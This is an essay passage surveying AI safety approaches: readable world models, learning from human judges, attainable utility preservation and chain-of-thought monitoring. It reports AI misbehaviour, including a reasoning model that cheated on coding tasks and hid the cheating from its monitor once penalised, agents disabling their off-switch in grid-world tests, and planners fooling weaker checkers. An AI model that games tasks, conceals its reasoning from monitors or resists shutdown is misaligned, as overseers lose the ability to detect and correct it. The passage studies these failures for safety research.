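The most obvious objection to all these designs is that a readable model will leave things out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to deliver packages along a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A verifier could prove the route safe in the model, and the robot could still drive into a forklift's path.

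Delgrange proposes tracking how well experience supports each part of the model, and treating the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. This helps when the gap is in a place or situation that the model classifies as unfamiliar. It may not help with a hazard the model has no variable for, such as fumes in a corridor the robot uses every day.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both replies are reasonable, although an explicit list of assumptions may still omit an important one.

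Their third reply is that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This shows that an accurate model can exist, but not that it can be expressed in human concepts. The planner might have the accurate model while the checker has only the readable one. The planner could then find plans that look safe to the checker but that the accurate model predicts will cause harm, as in the vault problem.

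### Specifications that miss what matters

Even a perfect prediction can't help a system avoid a harm that is missing from its specification. Wu and colleagues found that an existing set of kitchen safety tests concentrated on a few simple hazards and left out food poisoning and chemical accidents. Their own rules covered both, but they caution that their system can't protect against risks outside its rules.

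Dalrymple and colleagues agree that specifications are difficult. "Harm" is vague, and whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it. A simpler measure may match people's judgements of harm in ordinary cases but stop matching once an AI optimises for it. For example, a planner told to avoid broken bones might find a plan that poisons people instead.

They suggest demanding more than safety requires, for example by forbidding the AI to affect anything outside a small area. An AI couldn't paint every car on Earth under such a rule, but it could do many smaller jobs. They also suggest having AI systems propose specifications and look for cases where two specifications disagree, so that people can judge concrete examples. Most other approaches, they point out, need a formal statement of what the AI should do. But an approach that relied on people's reactions to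 predicted outcomes could catch some harms that nobody had written down, as long as those harms appeared in the mapping's output.

### The cost in capability

A world model that people can read may be a worse model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how she recognises her own mother. An AI limited to knowledge that it could express in verified code would lose the second kind of ability. The report describes verifiable world models as still hard to build.

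Human behaviour is especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose that the model should list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check the plan against every possibility. This keeps the model simple and the guarantee sound, but it can make the system very cautious. For example, somebody standing near a robot arm might lunge at it, so the verifier might reject any plan that moves the arm while anyone is in the room.

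According to Delgrange, present verification methods need an accurate model of the relevant hazards, require exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't work for large problems. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will greatly reduce the work of modelling and proof. They would also use strict models for the machinery and looser ones for the people around it.

A compromise would be to keep the more capable, unreadable model and connect it to a readable one. *A better open-source human-legible world-model* suggests using a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, such as Cyc, as the human-readable side of an interpretability system. A tool would match the database's entries to latent variables inside a language model. The matches could be approximate, and one entry could correspond to several variables. The AI would keep its more accurate predictions, and people would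 have a fixed vocabulary for reading them. People would still have to test the matches, and predictions about anything missing from the database would remain unreadable.

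## Arguments that safe task-directed AI can do without the mapping

The claim that safe task-directed AI requires the mapping is a strong one, because a single approach that worked without it would refute the claim. Such an approach might have the AI learn from people's judgements which actions to avoid, keep all its side effects small without naming any of them, or write out its reasoning in ordinary language. The converse objection is that an AI could be dangerous even if people could read its world model perfectly.

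### Learning from what people reject

Paul Christiano argued for learning from judgements in a comment under Yudkowsky's list of open problems. In his "act-based" design, the AI treats that page's example instruction, "paint all the cars pink", as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted, but she rejects steps that would poison someone or have huge side effects, and the AI learns to avoid similar steps. Nobody has to define a side effect or find one in the AI's world model, because her judgements replace both the safety specification and the prediction translated into human concepts.

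In the same comment on Arbital, Christiano gave these reasons for starting with learning:

- Which problems are hard to learn is an empirical question.
- A vague philosophical issue becomes a precise technical one once a better answer earns a higher reward.
- Researchers will have stronger learning systems later, so for now they should look for whatever learning can't solve.
- Hand-written solutions have a poor record against learned ones.

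Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he and Christiano might not be able to settle the question in time. If simple systems failed, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, and if they succeeded, Yudkowsky could say that the test cases were too much like the training cases. The decisive test might come only when a mistake could end the world. Yudkowsky also suspected that they disagreed about how dangerous it is to use a system whose workings nobody understands at an abstract level. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

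Christiano's story of the robot that only appeared to put a block into its slot gives each side some support. Adding data from the robot's joint sensors apparently fixed the problem. The sensors helped because they measured the arm itself, which the robot couldn't misrepresent by choosing a misleading camera angle. But an AI that could also interfere with the joint sensors would need another check.

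#### How strong the judge has to be

The later discussion was about an AI that has seen a few burritos and has to make another without poisoning anyone. Christiano felt hopeless about relying on the AI to extend the concept of a burrito correctly by itself. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a judge would accept if given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can actually run. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about the judge.

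He agreed that the judge would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful. But he thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the AI, which might be practical. If the judge examines 1% of cases and uses 50 times the AI's resources on each, it adds only 50% to the resources the AI already uses (0.01 × 50 = 0.5).

Occasional checks can train an AI, but they protect poorly against a single irreversible act, which would go unexamined 99 times in 100. The AI would have to apply the judge's standards correctly when nobody was checking. The judge could also examine every step of a dangerous plan in advance, as Christiano recommended, but that would take much more work.

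A stronger judge could still lose, because the AI might think of a trick that the judge didn't. Christiano proposed letting the judge inspect the AI's computation, and changing the training to make that computation easier to understand. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. So even the best version of learning from judgements seems to need something close to a mapping when the judge can be fooled. ARC's work on the vault, which Christiano co-wrote, addressed the same problem. The 2026 impossibility theorem is a reason to doubt that more feedback on behaviour alone would guarantee a solution.

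### Limiting side effects without naming them

Another approach is to discourage large effects of every kind, so that nobody has to list the bad ones. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty discourages breaking it even if nobody mentioned vases.

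The AI receives this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the ordinary reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the most reward the AI could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* after the action, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty comparable across situations, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

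In this example, each of the broom's plans is a single action, and the broom has three auxiliary goals: crossing the room, lighting the fire and fetching a book. The table's values for each Q are illustrative, and λ is 0.67, the default in the 2019 tests.

| Plan | Cross room | Light fire | Fetch book | Total change | Task score | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
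| Usual number of buckets | 9.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Pour all night | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.9999 | 0.665 |

The broom now stops after the usual number of buckets, even though none of its goals is about flooding. Any λ above about 0.002 would be enough to make it stop. AUP therefore doesn't need the translation step for this plan. It still needs a good prediction of how the flood would affect the broom's options, but no person has to read that prediction.

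#### Five small worlds

The first tests used tiny grid worlds, where an agent could complete its task but might also push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, undo its own good work, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. AUP agents with a perfect model of their world avoided all five problems, while an ordinary agent avoided only the last two. The auxiliary goals were random and contained no information about crates or people, and as few as five goals could be enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the same actions tend to damage many different goals.

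The results depended on what the agent compared the present with. In one test, the task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it broke. An agent that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken in that world, so the agent was penalized for as long as it stayed intact. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed the incentive to put the vase back.

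Delayed effects caused another failure. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second. Disabling it immediately seems to gain only one step of staying on, so the penalty before scaling is 1. The gain over being shut down is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. At the tests' value of 0.996, that is 250. A version that learned without a model disabled the switch, while the successful agents used their model to look several steps ahead.

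#### A larger game

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The side effects were changes to green cells, which the task reward ignored. The agent's single auxiliary goal was to increase the output of a network trained to compress the agent's view of the game into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

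| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These were good results for a method that had no information about green cells. But the researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The agent also stopped moving when the penalty was strong enough.

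SafeLife is much simpler than a real-world task such as painting all the world's cars. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, considers impact measures such as AUP limited to fairly simple environments because they need states that people can define and observe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with evaluators that people choose, and adjust λ based on observed failures.

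Osogami proposes limiting how many steps an AI may take without supervision, and extending the limit only when experience with shorter or similar sequences shows very low risk. This method needs no description of the world. However, the same keystrokes can be harmless on one computer and disastrous on another, so a sequence that was safe before may not be safe in a new situation.

### Do the auxiliary goals bring an ontology back?

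Random goals worked in the grid worlds partly because the designers had already divided those worlds into people, crates and switches. Each state specified their positions, so even a random goal could depend on whether the person was still there. An AI that receives camera images isn't given these positions. In SafeLife, a goal based on a random combination of the picture's contents did well on one task but reduced side effects only slightly on the other three. The learned goal was usually better, which suggests that the auxiliary goal has to reflect some of the world's structure, although not necessarily in human terms.

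The bigger gap is harm that barely affects the AI's own options. If the AI used a poisonous paint that made people ill in a distant town, its ability to pursue random goals about its camera images might hardly change, so the penalty would be close to zero. The designers could add a goal that depends on those people's health, but they would then have to identify people and health in the AI's world model, which is the same problem as with the diamond maximiser.

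A commenter, riceissa, raised a similar objection under *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), an essay Turner posted under his forum name. riceissa argued that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and the human ontology to judge which changes matter to people. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, replied that the auxiliary goals could be slightly wrong without causing a disaster, since the AI only has to preserve its ability to pursue them. Turner agreed, and thought his most promising approach would not need to learn human values.

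This reply is strongest for the danger of an AI gaining power and much weaker for the danger of poisonous paint. Taking over computers or money changes an AI's ability to pursue nearly any goal, whatever concepts the goal uses, so a rough set of auxiliary goals might be enough to discourage it.

John Wentworth used the example of people who care about the happiness of ghosts to illustrate a further difficulty with preserving people's ability to get what they want. An AI could preserve how happy these people expect the ghosts to be by deceiving the people, but it couldn't preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, because ghosts don't exist. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective. AUP tries to avoid the issue by discouraging the AI from taking power away from people.

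Later designs use human concepts explicitly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe the full state of the world, and suggests auxiliary goals such as a working off-switch and a preserved power supply. The design also rewards truthful messages, and its definition of truthfulness is an ontology mapping because it specifies which states and observations make each message true.

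Today's software agents often rely on simpler labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI to outside tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive". The specification treats these labels as advice, and someone has to label the tools correctly.

### Reading what the model writes

Some language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model has to plan in writing, people can read its plan without decoding its activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that this gives developers a valuable but fragile opportunity to monitor models. On hard enough tasks, the model needs the text as working memory, so at least some of the reasoning behind a harmful plan should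 appear in it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found good evidence for this. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote openly that it was going to. A weaker model that read this text caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model heavily for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, which made the text less informative.

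Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. But using a hint is easy, so the models didn't need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the tasks hard enough to require written steps and found that models needed substantial help to hide what they were doing.

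The experiments with Anthropic's Jacobian lens also found signs of reasoning that did not appear in the text. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored invented search results without saying so. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

Written reasoning is best seen as a partial mapping that the model performs itself. It works to the extent that the model plans in human language and has no incentive to disguise its plans. It is also more likely to include the steps towards a goal than consequences that don't affect the goal. A broom that planned in writing might work out how many buckets it needed and never mention the floor. A user could ask about the floor, but she would again need a reason to believe the answer.

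### The same concepts with different purposes

A critic of Ruthenis's proposal to read an AI's world model objected that two agents with the same ontology could have very different purposes, and so behave very differently. One broom might use its knowledge of floods to keep the workshop dry, and another to flood it as quickly as possible. Reading either broom's world model would show that pouring all night causes a flood, but not whether the broom wants a flood.

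Ruthenis replied that he had never claimed an AI with human concepts would have good goals. Knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anybody want to maximise paperclips. People would use the mapping to specify a new agent's goals, but they would still have to choose a good goal and make sure the agent pursued it.

Another commenter doubted that people could take any trained world model and find suitable goals in it. The model might contain several rough versions of one human concept and leave out other concepts, depending on how its developers trained it. In that case, people would need to influence how the AI learned its concepts as well as read them afterwards.

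Both objections are about whether a mapping is enough, so they leave open whether it is necessary. They matter less when people use the mapping to check each plan, because a plan that floods the workshop is unacceptable whatever the broom's purpose. But the mapping would have to be far more reliable for a planner that aims to cause a flood than for one that causes floods only by accident, because the first would search for plans that the mapping misrepresents.

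### When each approach could replace the mapping

Learning from people's judgements could be enough when they can see the result for themselves and easily correct mistakes. This applies to a robot that loads boxes or an assistant that drafts letters, even if it does the job better than people. But if an AI can produce a bad and irreversible result that its judges would accept, they need some way to find out what it predicts will happen.

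Attainable utility preservation (AUP) may be enough for a robot in a small, well-modelled space where most serious damage would also limit what the robot could do next. It might also discourage a much more capable AI from gaining power, although nobody has shown this outside simple simulations. It can't replace the mapping for tasks meant to change the world on a large scale, such as painting every car, because the intended effects would be large and the harmful ones might add little to the penalty.

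Written reasoning could be enough for language models on long tasks that they can't do without writing, as long as developers don't train them to make the text look good. It becomes less dependable as models learn to do more of the work without writing, and it would help little with a robot that plans in images or movements.

Combining the approaches would cover more cases. For example, an agent that edits files could work on a copy, write out its plan, and ask before deleting anything. A separate mapping is hardest to do without when an AI can plan beyond what its judges understand, the harm would be irreversible, and neither the AI's own options nor its written reasoning would reveal the harm.
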